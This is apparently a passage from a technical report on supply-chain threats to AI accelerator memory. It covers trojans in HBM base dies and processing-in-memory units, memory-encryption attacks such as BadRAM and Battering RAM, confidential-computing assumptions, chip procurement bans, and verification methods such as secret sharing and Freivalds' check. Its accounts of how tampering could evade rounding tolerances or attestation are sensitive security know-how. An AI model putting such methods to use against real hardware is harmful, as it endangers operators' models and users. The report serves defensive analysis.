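| Status in early December 2026 | Proof of concept | Working card and server on show | Introduced, first PC chipset in development |

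No JEDEC standard for PIM appears to exist yet. HBM-PIM uses standard commands, but Samsung defines what they do in PIM mode. Work has begun on a PIM standard for LPDDR6, and Samsung hoped for a first specification in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A standard could help with security if it led several makers to offer PIM with identical behaviour, because a buyer could then run the same calculation on two companies' memory and compare the results.

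### One altered weight, one altered addition

A small example shows what the accelerator loses. Suppose a layer has two rows of three weights, (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), and the input is (1, 2, 2). The correct outputs are

y₁ = 2·1 + (−1)·2 + 3·2 = 6

y₂ = 0·1 + 4·2 + 1·2 = 10

An accelerator using ordinary memory reads all six weights, and its controller checks their error code before the multiplication starts. With PIM, the accelerator sends three inputs and receives the results, 6 and 10.

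If the last weight in the first row reaches the arithmetic unit as 5 instead of 3, the first output becomes 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. Changing the weight in row i and column j by δ changes output i by δxⱼ, so the error grows with the size of xⱼ and is zero when xⱼ is zero.

Suppose instead that all six weights arrive intact, but the adder adds an extra 4. The first output is again 10. The accelerator receives (10, 10) in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them or detect the error in either.

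In a real model, a row might have 4,096 weights. An accelerator with ordinary memory would receive them in 256 blocks, each with its own check bits. If a single HBM-PIM unit handled the row, the accelerator would receive one block of 16 partial sums. An error code on that block could show that the sums had not changed since the unit produced them, but not that the unit had calculated them correctly.

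Reading the weights back would catch only some of these faults:

| What is altered | Would reading back the weights reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| A stored weight | Yes, if the change is still there during the test |
| A weight on its way from the bank to the arithmetic unit | No |
| An input on its way to the unit | No |
| A multiplication or addition | No |
| An instruction in the unit's program | No |

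The last four faults don't change the stored weights, so an operator who compared them with the original would find a perfect match. A trojan in the arithmetic unit wouldn't need a rare trigger to pass this test. The accelerator has to leave PIM mode to read the weights, and a circuit that tampers only with PIM calculations would do nothing during an ordinary read.

An altered addition does not violate weight integrity, because the arithmetic still uses the weights the operator loaded, but it makes the model give wrong answers. An operator who uses PIM therefore has to ensure the integrity of both the weights and the calculation.

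The accelerator could recompute some results or check them mathematically, but rounding makes this harder. FP16 keeps only 11 significant binary digits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. An untampered PIM result can therefore differ slightly from what a GPU would get with more precise arithmetic. Unless the check reproduces the same roundings in the same order, it has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker could keep changes within that tolerance.

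### What a trojan in an arithmetic unit could recognise

PIM may also make it easier for a trojan to find its target. A trojan in the base die of a standard stack handles unlabelled blocks and has to infer which ones contain weights. When a PIM arithmetic unit receives an instruction to multiply a bank's contents by an input and add up the products, those contents are almost certainly weights or part of the KV cache.

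The unit also receives the inputs, which depend on the user's prompt. With ordinary HBM, many of these intermediate values can stay in the accelerator's caches and never reach the memory. A trojan in a PIM unit could therefore use a pattern in the inputs as its trigger. It is unknown whether a small circuit could recognise a particular prompt this way, and no published trojan appears to target HBM-PIM or AiM.

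Steering a model would still be difficult. Each MI100 in Samsung's cluster had 512 arithmetic units across four stacks, and each unit could reach only two banks. A trojan in one unit would handle an even smaller fragment of the model than a trojan in a base die.

HBM-PIM has one advantage against a dishonest foundry: the weights stay in the core dies during a PIM calculation, so a trojan in the base die cannot alter them in transit. The trojan could still tamper with the inputs, instructions and results that pass through the base die, or change the weights while the operator loads them. Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *Memory-Centric Computing* that computing in memory avoids moving data over the bus between memory and processor, which they consider one of the most exposed data movements in a computer.

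### Why encrypted memory cannot compute

Some processors encrypt data before sending it to memory, which protects the data from anyone who controls the memory. But a PIM unit cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted weights.

Counter-mode encryption, a common method, XORs each piece of data with a secret pad of the same length, which flips a bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1. For example, if the weight is 5 (0101 in binary) and the pad is 1100, the memory stores 1001, which is 9.

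If a PIM unit multiplies the stored value by an input of 3, it gets 27 instead of the correct 15. Removing the pad afterwards doesn't help, because XOR with 1100 turns 27 into 23. This encryption scrambles the relationships between numbers that arithmetic depends on.

The unit could decrypt the weights first, but the operator would then have to trust the memory with the key. In *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures*, Ghoflsaz Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini (2025) write that the memory would need its own means of proving its identity and starting up securely, and that someone would have to verify that its supply chain had not added a backdoor. They doubt that this is feasible with current hardware. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but it is orders of magnitude slower. They instead split the data into disguised shares, one of which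 the memory can safely process.

Unlike many memory studies, Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues explicitly include PIM units that inject faults into a calculation in their threat model. They tested their method on UPMEM's DDR4 modules, which have small general-purpose processors in the memory chips. Nobody appears to have tried it on HBM-PIM.

### Attacks by software

Software can also attack memory that computes. As with a misused repair table, the chip's circuitry stays unchanged.

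In HBM-PIM, the obvious targets are the mode switch and the programs in the arithmetic units. Software that can write to the reserved addresses could load a different program and change what the units calculate. It could also use the units to overwrite stored weights, because their instructions can write to the banks. The accelerator can presumably block ordinary programs from these addresses, but that would not stop an attacker who controlled its driver or firmware.

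Researchers have demonstrated two other kinds of software attack, though not on HBM-PIM. *PuDHammer* (Yüksel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) examines a technique that uses the DRAM cells themselves to calculate. When a controller opens several rows of a bank at once, their charges mix, and the result can serve as a logical operation. This also makes RowHammer, in which repeatedly opening one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, much worse.

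Researchers tested 316 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers. In the most extreme case, the new technique flipped the first bit with about 1/159 of the repetitions RowHammer needed. On one SK hynix module with a built-in RowHammer defence, it caused on average 11,340 times as many bit flips as RowHammer did. An adapted version of the industry's latest defence slowed 60 simulated workloads by 48% on average.

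Bit flips from this attack could corrupt weights, but they change the stored copy, so reading the weights back would reveal them. The attack also required a special test board that broke the DRAM's timing rules, and the tested chips had no error correction. HBM-PIM, by contrast, opens one row in each of many banks and does its arithmetic in separate circuits, so the PuDHammer figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable it is.

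The second attack, IMPACT, threatens only secrecy. Kanellopoulos, Bostancı and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Amplifying Main Memory-Based Timing Covert and Side Channels using Processing-in-Memory Operations*. Reading from a row that is already open took 74 fewer processor cycles than opening another, so one program can time its own accesses to work out which rows another has been using. Caches normally interfere with this timing, but PIM operations go directly to the memory.

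In simulations, two cooperating programs could secretly exchange data at 12.87 or 14.16 megabits per second, depending on the type of PIM. The 2026 overview by the same research group gives 14.8 for the faster type. A spying program could also learn properties of a person's genome from a DNA analysis running on the same machine, at 7.57 megabits per second and with 96% accuracy. The two best defences slowed the system by 26% and 15%. IMPACT is much less of a threat to an operator who does not share a machine with strangers, but a trojan would also work on a dedicated machine.

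### Who designs and makes the units

Samsung designed HBM-PIM's arithmetic units and made them on its own 20 nm DRAM dies, so no outside foundry was involved. PIM gives memory makers work that the accelerator used to do, unlike NVIDIA's NVHBM, which moves circuitry out of their hands.

Samsung also supplies much of the software. Its 2023 presentation describes a compiler that decides which operations to run in memory and a library that carries them out. Samsung also offers a simulator for LPDDR5X-PIM. A customer who compared the memory's results with the simulator's could expose a trojan added by a dishonest factory employee, but not one that Samsung itself wanted to hide, because Samsung supplies both.

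With ordinary HBM, a memory maker that alters a weight has to evade an error check on another company's chip. With HBM-PIM, the memory maker's hardware stores the weights, multiplies them and returns the result. The accelerator's designer could add checks on the results, but the memory doesn't need them to operate normally.

SK hynix's plans for AiM might divide the work among more companies. SK hynix wants to make the memory and the arithmetic circuits as separate dies and bond them together, which would avoid the loss of storage capacity. It could have a foundry make the arithmetic die, as it already does with HBM4 base dies, although customers would still depend on SK hynix for the design.

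Samsung describes itself as the only company that designs and makes memory and also offers contract manufacturing at 4 nm and below, according to SamMobile (2026). In a PC with GAIA and LPDDR5X-PIM, Samsung would supply the memory, the arithmetic units inside it and the processor that receives their results.

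## How confidential computing and procurement law treat memory makers today

Operators worried about tampered memory currently have two kinds of protection. Confidential computing uses encryption and isolation to protect sensitive work on somebody else's machines, but NVIDIA designed its version assuming that the HBM inside the GPU's package is safe. Procurement rules in China and the United States exclude some memory makers by name, without requiring anyone to examine their chips.

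### Where the encryption stops

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from the owner of the machine. A company can rent GPUs from a cloud provider, load a secret model, and expect that the provider's administrators can't read or alter it. NVIDIA describes its H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The GPU works with an Intel or AMD processor that shields the customer's virtual machine from the rest of the server.

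The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describes how data reach the GPU. For a model's weights, the steps are roughly these:

1. The GPU signs an attestation report on its firmware and configuration, and the customer compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA.
2. The customer's virtual machine encrypts the weights, adds an authentication tag, and puts them in a staging area that the GPU can reach.
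3. The GPU fetches the weights, checks the tag, decrypts them and writes them to HBM.
4. For every token, the GPU reads the plain weights back from HBM.

The GPU checks the tag only while loading the model. After that, every read passes through a base die, and only the ordinary error codes protect the data.

The white paper also explains why encryption alone would not protect the link between processor and GPU. An attacker could still introduce silent errors into encrypted data, so every message carries an authentication tag. They could also record a valid message and send it again, so both ends count the messages. A trojan in a base die could alter or repeat data in the same ways, but NVIDIA describes no tags or counters for HBM.

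### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's position on the H100 is clear. It does not encrypt the HBM, which it describes as "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools".

Published accounts disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 GPU introduced HBM encryption, but no cloud provider offered that GPU in confidential mode at the time, so the researchers could not test it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, wrote that HBM stays unencrypted on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) likewise states that the hardware controls which code may read the weights but stores them unencrypted.

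The release notes from NVIDIA (2025) support the later accounts. They mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, but not for the B200, which uses HBM. NVIDIA would have little reason to leave out such a selling point, so Blackwell very probably does not encrypt its HBM.

NVIDIA therefore draws its boundary around the package, not the GPU die. Verma and Drean describe the threat model more strictly, saying it assumes that an attacker can read and write any data outside the die. Taken literally, that would include data in HBM, because the base die and core dies are separate from the GPU die.

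NVIDIA has published less about Vera Rubin, its newest platform. VentureBeat reports that a rack with 72 of the platform's GPUs "encrypts every bus", but it describes only connections among GPUs and processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes encryption on the links between chips. Neither source states whether the GPU encrypts its HBM4.

Confidential computing stays fast because it treats HBM as trusted. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential mode reduced a language model's output by 1.0 to 7.5% in tests on Blackwell. Verma and Drean measured much larger losses with software that NVIDIA had not adapted, but they attribute those losses to traffic between chips and found almost no slowdown in calculations inside the GPU.

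*CloakLM* argues, perhaps too pessimistically, that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access prohibitively. The RTX PRO 6000 already encrypts its memory traffic and has roughly a fifth of the B200's memory bandwidth, so a B200 would need about five times as much encryption circuitry. That would be expensive but doesn't look impossible. Authentication tags would add to the cost.

Other chip designers require less trust in memory makers. Intel and AMD encrypt the DRAM that their server processors use in confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an encryption engine sits in the memory controller on the processor die, so the memory modules hold only encrypted data. They also cite a confidential-computing design for the IPU, an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. The IPU keeps its working data in memory on the processor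 die, which removes the need to trust a separate memory maker for those data. But each IPU has only about 0.9 gigabytes of this memory, so a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would fill more than 150 IPUs.

### An assumption about outsiders

NVIDIA's list of threats hasn't changed since Nertney's (2023) white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The list covers "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into the connection between a processor and its memory modules, but "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope.

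Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, class HBM probing as a sophisticated attack. An attacker would have to open the package and get through protective layers and dense wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip. These obstacles are a good reason not to worry much about a thief or a dishonest data-centre technician, but most of them do not apply to the company that made the stack.

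| Obstacle for an outsider with a probe | Does it hinder the maker of the stack? |
| --- | --- |
| Getting access to the server | No, the operator installs the stack there |
| Opening the package without breaking it | No, the maker finishes the stack before packaging |
| Connecting to thousands of fine wires | No, the base die already connects to them |
| Leaving no physical evidence | Yes, a trojan stays in the chip, where an inspector could find it |

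The white papers acknowledge that a server which has just started up has "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors", and they recommend attestation to confirm that the vendors "did the right thing". A successful attestation is good evidence that NVIDIA made the GPU and that the GPU is running approved firmware in the right configuration. A trojan in the base die would not change the GPU's maker, firmware or configuration, so the GPU would still pass attestation.

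Attestation reflects some changes in the memory, such as channel repairs on Hopper GPUs. But a record of which channels work does not show whether the base die contains a few thousand extra gates.

Encrypting HBM would not be enough to protect weight integrity either. In the earlier example of counter-mode encryption, the weight 5 (0101 in binary) and the pad 1100 give the stored value 1001. A trojan that flips the last stored bit produces 1000. The GPU then removes the pad and gets 0100, or 4. The trojan has changed the weight by one without the key or any information about the original value.

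Other encryption methods scramble a whole block when any bit of it changes, so the trojan would lose this fine control. It could still corrupt the block at random or return an outdated block that decrypts correctly. Two attacks on ordinary server memory have shown that this last weakness is serious.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham developed both attacks. In each, the processor encrypted its memory but relied on the memory to use the addresses it received.

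BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, tampers with a small chip on a memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. If the reported size is larger than the real one, the processor uses addresses for cells that don't exist, and the module maps those addresses to cells that already have another address. The processor blocks the attacker from a victim's normal addresses, but not from these duplicates. SecurityWeek reports that the method cost about $10 and completely defeated the attestation of SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines.

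An attacker can replay old data without breaking the encryption. Let E(a, w) be the encrypted form of a value w at address a. It depends on the key, the address and the value, but not on when the value was written. Suppose the victim writes w₁ to address a and later replaces it with w₂. An attacker who saved E(a, w₁) can put it back, and the processor will decrypt it to w₁ without detecting that the value is out of date.

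Replaying old memory blocks is less useful against weights than against most other data. Weights normally stay the same while a model is in service, so there may be no older value worth restoring. Each protected virtual machine also gets a new key, which makes blocks saved from an earlier session useless. A trojan in unencrypted HBM has no such limits and could return any block from any address.

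AMD could repair much of the damage from BadRAM. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10. It notes that an attacker might not need physical access, because privileged software could be enough if the memory module leaves its size information unlocked. According to the security company Eclypsium, AMD supplied updated firmware to server makers and recommended modules that lock this information. Intel's SGX, a similar protection, already prevented BadRAM from corrupting memory directly, though some versions let the attacker read parts of it.

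Battering RAM followed in 2025 and has no such fix. The researchers built a device for about $50 that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. It passes everything through correctly while the computer starts up. Once the attacker flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

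The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot stop this attack. Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist attackers with physical access. AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigation. Intel advised customers to guard their machines and said that an encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors can provide additional protection. Intel describes the attack as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4.

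Newer memory is also vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how another group read encrypted data from the bus of DDR5 systems in October 2025. Intel again called the attack out of scope, as did AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The attack read bus traffic without altering it, so it broke confidentiality but not integrity.

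### What carries over to HBM

These attacks would not be as cheap against HBM. Nobody can pull an HBM stack out of a GPU the way they can remove a memory module. The trade in desoldered stacks shows that people can remove and reuse them, but attaching one to an accelerator takes industrial equipment. A device like the one in Battering RAM would have to fit inside the package and connect to 1,024 or 2,048 data wires. NVIDIA's assumption about everyday tools therefore seems sound against an attacker with $50.

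However, the base die already sits where the Battering RAM device does, between the processor and the memory cells. A trojan there could also behave correctly during every test and redirect reads later. Redirection could even be easier in HBM because, without encryption, a block from the wrong address is still readable, and the GPU's error-correcting code may not catch the switch.

Battering RAM is only indirect evidence about HBM. The researchers could flip a switch at the right moment, but a trojan needs a trigger. They also controlled software on the machine and could work out which addresses mattered, while a base die handles unlabelled fragments of a model. The attack does show that redirecting addresses can be enough to defeat a processor that encrypts its memory, and NVIDIA's GPUs do not appear to encrypt HBM.

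The replies from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA also show that they classify threats by the kind of access an attacker has to the machine. This leaves a gap, because a dishonest memory maker doesn't need access when the operator brings the chip into the data centre and switches it on.

### China's decision on Micron

Governments have been more willing than chip designers to treat a memory maker as a possible attacker. On 31 March 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review of the products Micron sells in China. According to the notice, translated in DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), the review aimed to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure from "hidden dangers" in products.

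The review took 51 days. On 21 May the agency announced that Micron had failed and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying its products. The agency did not exclude Micron from the rest of the Chinese market.

The agency published almost no evidence. Its statement gave no details of the risks that the review had found, according to JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023). The description of their severity also varies by translation. Fortune (2023), carrying Bloomberg's report, translates the wording as "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks, while *China warns against Micron's cybersecurity risks* (Yang, 2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, translates it as "serious hidden problems of network security". Either phrase could mean a trojan, an ordinary flaw, or a general worry about an American supplier.

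Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reports that the US Commerce Department responded that China's claims about Micron had "no basis in fact". Outsiders cannot check either government's position, so China's decision is very weak evidence that anyone has tampered with Micron's memory. China does not appear to have withdrawn the decision.

### The US ban on CXMT, YMTC and SMIC

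The American rule is Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022. It names three Chinese companies: the DRAM maker CXMT, the flash memory maker YMTC and the foundry SMIC. The government can add other companies it finds are owned by, controlled by or connected to certain foreign governments.

The ban has two parts, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from these companies. They also may not buy products that use such parts from other suppliers if the chips are in "critical systems", the law's term for national security systems.

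Neither part is in force yet; the prohibitions take effect on 23 December 2027. The council that writes federal purchasing rules published a draft on 17 February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* notes that the draft also covers the three companies' affiliates.

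The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a policy institute that regards Chinese chips as a threat to federal agencies, notes that the council explicitly cited the risk of tampering among its reasons. The institute's comment also emphasises China's ambition to dominate the market for basic chips. A ban on these grounds doesn't require anyone to have found a trojan, and the US government does not appear to have published evidence of one in CXMT or YMTC memory. As with the Micron decision, the argument is based on what a company could do and who might be able to compel it.

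### Whether the rules reach a base die from another company

The US law can apply to a base die separately from the rest of the stack. It covers chips "designed, produced or provided by" a listed company, according to Akin Gump's *New Prohibition on Federal Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2023). A base die from SMIC would therefore count even if SK hynix had made every core die above it. A base die that CXMT designed would also count, even if another foundry fabricated it.

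China's decision names Micron's products, so whether it covers a memory stack depends on who sells the stack. Micron's HBM4E should still count as a Micron product after TSMC takes over production of the base die. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the decision applies when a Chinese operator buys another company's accelerator that contains Micron memory.

The table applies both rules to some stacks, the last three of which are hypothetical. The answers are interpretations of the published wording, which no court appears to have tested.

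| Stack | China's Micron decision | Section 5949 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micron HBM4E with a TSMC base die | Covered if Micron sells it directly, unclear inside an accelerator | Not covered |
| SK hynix HBM4 with a TSMC base die | Not covered | Not covered |
| CXMT core dies on a base die from an unlisted foundry | Not covered | Covered |
| SK hynix core dies on a base die from SMIC | Not covered | Covered |
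| Samsung core dies on a base die that CXMT designed | Not covered | Covered |

Section 5949 doesn't affect SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, the three main HBM makers, as they operate now. A federal agency can buy accelerators that contain their memory, and the ban doesn't require anyone to check the base dies, whether the memory makers or their foundries produced them. The same is true in China for SK hynix and Samsung. Memory containing a trojan planted by a dishonest employee at an approved company would break neither country's rule.

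Excluding a supplier can still reduce risk because it removes that company's opportunity to tamper with the hardware, even if nobody could have found the trojan afterwards. But it also concentrates purchases on the remaining suppliers, which the operator must then trust more heavily. This drawback is greater with only three main HBM makers than it would be with dozens.

As a side effect, the US ban could help anyone who wants to inspect the hardware, because it gives buyers a reason to ask who made the base die under each stack of memory, which they have rarely had. A contractor that sells GPU servers to an agency will need some confidence that none of the chips, including that die, come from a listed company.

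## Computing on weights in trusted and untrusted memory

Neither confidential computing nor procurement law lets an operator check what a memory chip does with the weights, and processing-in-memory (PIM) makes checking harder. In response, some researchers assume that the memory may be hostile and have the processor verify its results. Others put the memory inside the trusted computing base, in designs that protect the weights from thieves, cloud administrators and other customers, but not from the memory's maker.

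### Splitting each weight in two

*SecNDP* (Xiong, Ke and colleagues, 2022) trusts the processor but assumes that arithmetic units in the memory may contain a trojan that leaks data or returns false results. It uses secret sharing, which splits each number into two shares, neither of which reveals anything on its own.

In the following example, all arithmetic is modulo 256, so numbers start again from 0 after 255. The weights are (3, 5) and the input is (2, 4), so the correct answer is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26.

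1. The processor generates a secret random number, called a pad, for each weight. Here the pads are (10, 20).
2. It subtracts the pads from the weights and stores the resulting shares in memory. 3 − 10 = −7, which is 249 modulo 256, and 5 − 20 = −15, which is 241.
3. The memory multiplies its shares by the input. 249·2 + 241·4 = 1,462, so it returns 182.
4. The processor does the same with the pads and gets 10·2 + 20·4 = 100.
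5. It adds the two results. 182 + 100 = 282, which is 26 modulo 256.

This works because each weight w is the sum of its share w − r and its pad r, so (w − r)x + rx = wx. An attacker who reads the stored values 249 and 241 learns nothing about the weights from them, because any two weights could produce those values with suitable pads. But the memory receives the input unencrypted.

The processor computes the pads when it needs them, using the standard cipher AES with a secret key, the weight's address and a version number. Storing the pads in memory would defeat the purpose of PIM, because reading them would take as much traffic as reading the weights.

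Generating pads is the main overhead. The processor has to generate a pad for every weight the memory multiplies and multiply that pad by the same input, so the method reduces memory traffic but saves no arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the processor in their simulated system needs ten AES engines to keep up with eight memory units at full speed. The units in each HBM-PIM stack can read 1.2 terabytes of weights per second, and keeping up with them would require almost 90 engines of the same speed.

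Language models would also need much more storage. Each share must have as many bits as the final sum, or the sum will wrap round and lose information. Adding 8,192 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 28 bits, which in practice means using 32. An 8-bit weight would therefore take four times its normal space, which would cancel the fourfold bandwidth advantage that Samsung claims for HBM-PIM.

### Tags that expose a wrong result

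Secret sharing hides the weights but does not protect the calculation from tampering. If a trojan returned 183 instead of 182, the processor would get 27 and could not detect the error. Xiong and colleagues therefore add linear tags, secret checksums that remain valid through multiplication and addition.

Suppose the processor chooses a secret number s = 6 and a prime q = 101. The tag of a weight w is sw modulo q, so the tags of 3 and 5 are 18 and 30. Applying the input to the tags gives 2·18 + 4·30 = 156, or 55 modulo 101. The correct answer, 26, passes because 6·26 is also 156, while the false answer, 27, fails because 6·27 = 162, or 61 modulo 101.

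A separate tag for every weight would take up too much space, so one tag covers all the weights that multiply the same input. In a layer with m outputs, each input has m weights, w₁ to wₘ, and their tag is

T = w₁sᵐ + w₂sᵐ⁻¹ + … + wₘs (mod q)

The processor applies the same formula to the m results and compares the outcome with the combined tags. Any given set of false results passes this check for at most m values of s. SecNDP uses q = 2¹²⁷ − 1, so with 4,096 results, a forgery has about a 2⁻¹¹⁵ chance of passing. Each 16-byte tag covers 8,192 bytes of two-byte weights, so the tags add 0.2% to the storage.

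An operator running a model with public weights needs the tags but doesn't need to keep the weights secret. It can store the weights unencrypted, which avoids the wider shares and the pads for individual weights. It still has to mask the tags, because anyone who knew the weight 3 and its tag 18 could work out that s = 6 and forge other results, but the processor would generate only one 16-byte pad for every 4,096 weights. A company with secret weights could do the same if it worried about tampering but not about leaks.

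Tags also remove the advantage of a rare trigger, because the processor can check them after every calculation.

### Freivalds' check

The linear tag is a variant of an older method. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product without repeating the whole multiplication. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, x the input and y the result from the memory. The processor chooses a secret row of numbers v, computes t = vW once in advance, and tests whether

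vy = tx

If y = Wx, both sides equal vWx.

In the earlier PIM example, the weight matrix had the rows (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), the input was (1, 2, 2), and the correct outputs were (6, 10). With v = (5, 3), the processor computes t = (10, 7, 18). The correct outputs pass because 5·6 + 3·10 and 10·1 + 7·2 + 18·2 both equal 60. An altered weight or a faulty adder could change the outputs to (10, 10), which gives 80 and fails. An attacker who knew v could return (9, 5), which also gives 60, so v must stay secret.

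With v = (sᵐ, …, s) and arithmetic modulo q, the entries of t are the SecNDP tags. The row v can also consist of random zeros and ones, but a wrong result can then pass the check up to half the time. The processor would need 20 independent rows to reduce that chance to about one in a million.

Recomputing a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes 16.8 million multiplications, but checking it with one row takes only 8,192. The processor reads t and does not need to read W. An accelerator could therefore check every result from a processing element in the base die, rather than only a sample, provided the arithmetic is exact.

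### Speedups and their baselines

In simulations, SecNDP ran recommendation models 2.36 to 4.33 times as fast as an unprotected processor that did all the work itself, and a medical data analysis 7.46 times as fast. Unprotected computing memory achieved 2.46 to 4.44 times and 7.46 times, so the protection caused little slowdown. The energy saving was 8% with tags and 18%, the figure given in the abstract, without them.

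Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, tested a similar method on real hardware. They used 20 UPMEM memory modules with 2,560 small processors. Their baseline was an Intel Xeon server processor, with and without TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines. The table shows their best speedups.

| Task | Compared with unprotected Xeon | Compared with Xeon using TDX | Compared with unprotected UPMEM |
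| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, pads processed in advance | 14.28× | 14.66× | 4% slower |
| Neural network, pads processed at run time | 1.14× | not given | about 13 times slower |
| Recommendation lookups, 24 GB | 6.44× | 9.80× | 4% slower |
| Logistic regression training | 5.85× | about the same | up to 4.9 times slower |
| Linear regression training | 2.57× | 2.64× | 9.2 times slower |

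The neural network has public weights and private inputs, so the pads mask the inputs. The processor then has to multiply each pad by every weight, which means reading the whole model from ordinary memory. PIM is supposed to avoid this traffic, and the speedup would be much greater than 1.14 without the traffic.

Doing this work in advance raises the speedup to more than 14-fold. But a pad can safely mask only one input, so the processor must repeat the work for each new input. The 14-fold figures appear to leave out the advance work, which the paper reports separately. A server that answers requests around the clock would have little idle time for this preparation.

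The results are also weak evidence about AI accelerators, because a GPU with HBM reads memory much faster than a Xeon does.

### Nonlinear steps and rounding

Linear tags can verify only addition and multiplication by known inputs, but a neural network also applies nonlinear functions between its layers. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues can run these functions in the memory with Yao's garbled circuits. The processor encrypts the truth tables of a small circuit, and the memory evaluates the circuit without access to the underlying values. In one logistic regression test, switching to garbled circuits and back took about 9% of the running time.

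Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow object in *Memclave* (2026) that this method does not verify nonlinear steps performed in the memory. The simplest solution is to run those steps on the accelerator, which usually has to add up HBM-PIM's partial sums anyway.

Rounding is harder to avoid. Secret sharing depends on exact arithmetic that wraps around, but floating-point arithmetic rounds its results and does not wrap around. Xiong and colleagues therefore convert their data to integers or fixed-point numbers. In their recommendation model, using 8-bit numbers increased the prediction error by at most 0.07%. But HBM-PIM's units use floating-point numbers, so they cannot process such shares or produce results that pass an exact tag check.

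An operator could still use Freivalds' check with a tolerance. Suppose each of 4,096 outputs has a typical rounding error of e, and v consists of random +1s and −1s. The errors partly cancel, leaving a typical difference between vy and tx of √4,096 · e = 64e. The accelerator would have to accept differences of at least this size, so an attacker could change a single output by dozens of times its normal rounding error.

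Checking the outputs in 64 groups of 64 would reduce the typical difference to 8e, but it would take about 1.6% as many multiplications as recomputing the layer, compared with 0.05% for a single check. Either method would catch crude corruption, but it is unclear whether an attacker could steer a model with many small changes that all stay within the tolerance.

### Designs that trust the memory

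If the operator trusts the memory with the key, the memory can decrypt the weights, compute on them normally and encrypt the results. It can use any number format and any nonlinear function. But a trojan in the memory also has access to the key and the decrypted weights.

*InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) extends the trusted computing base to the logic layer of a stacked memory, which corresponds to an HBM base die, to protect the link between processor and memory from an outsider. According to *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), the logic layer checks an authentication tag on each write and creates a new one for each read. A trojan in this layer could alter a weight and then create a valid tag for it, much as a trojan in an NVHBM controller could create a valid link checksum.

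*PIM-Enclave* (Duy and Lee, 2021) considers an attacker who controls the operating system and can tap or tamper with the memory bus. It adds an encryption engine and access controls to each memory bank, and assumes that the bank, its processor and these controls are secure. Like NVIDIA, it relies on tightly integrated memory being difficult to probe, but that difficulty does not hinder the memory's maker.

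In *YAVIN*, Fang, Tegge and colleagues (2026) trust the processor and the DRAM but not the bus or the memory controller. Their design computes with the DRAM cells themselves and encrypts all data that leave the trusted region. In simulations with 8-bit numbers, this protection increased computation time by 14% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 and by 557% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The increase for Llama was small partly because its matrix multiplications already took about 25 minutes without protection.

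This division of trust could suit custom HBM, where the memory controller is in the base die. If honest core dies encrypted and authenticated the data, a trojan in the base die could not change weights in transit undetected. But the core dies would need new circuitry, and Fang and colleagues do not appear to explain how the memory would detect a controller that ordered the wrong calculation.

Memclave, by Choudhari and colleagues, protects UPMEM modules with software alone. Normally, the server's operating system can replace the programs in the memory's processors. Memclave gives control of these processors to a small trusted hypervisor, the software layer beneath the operating system, and puts a loader in the memory that accepts only authenticated programs. The loader also guards against hijacked programs, since UPMEM's processors have none of the standard protections against hijacking,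 as *PIMROP* (2026) notes. At realistic sizes, a neural network took at most 1.5 times as long with Memclave as on unprotected UPMEM.

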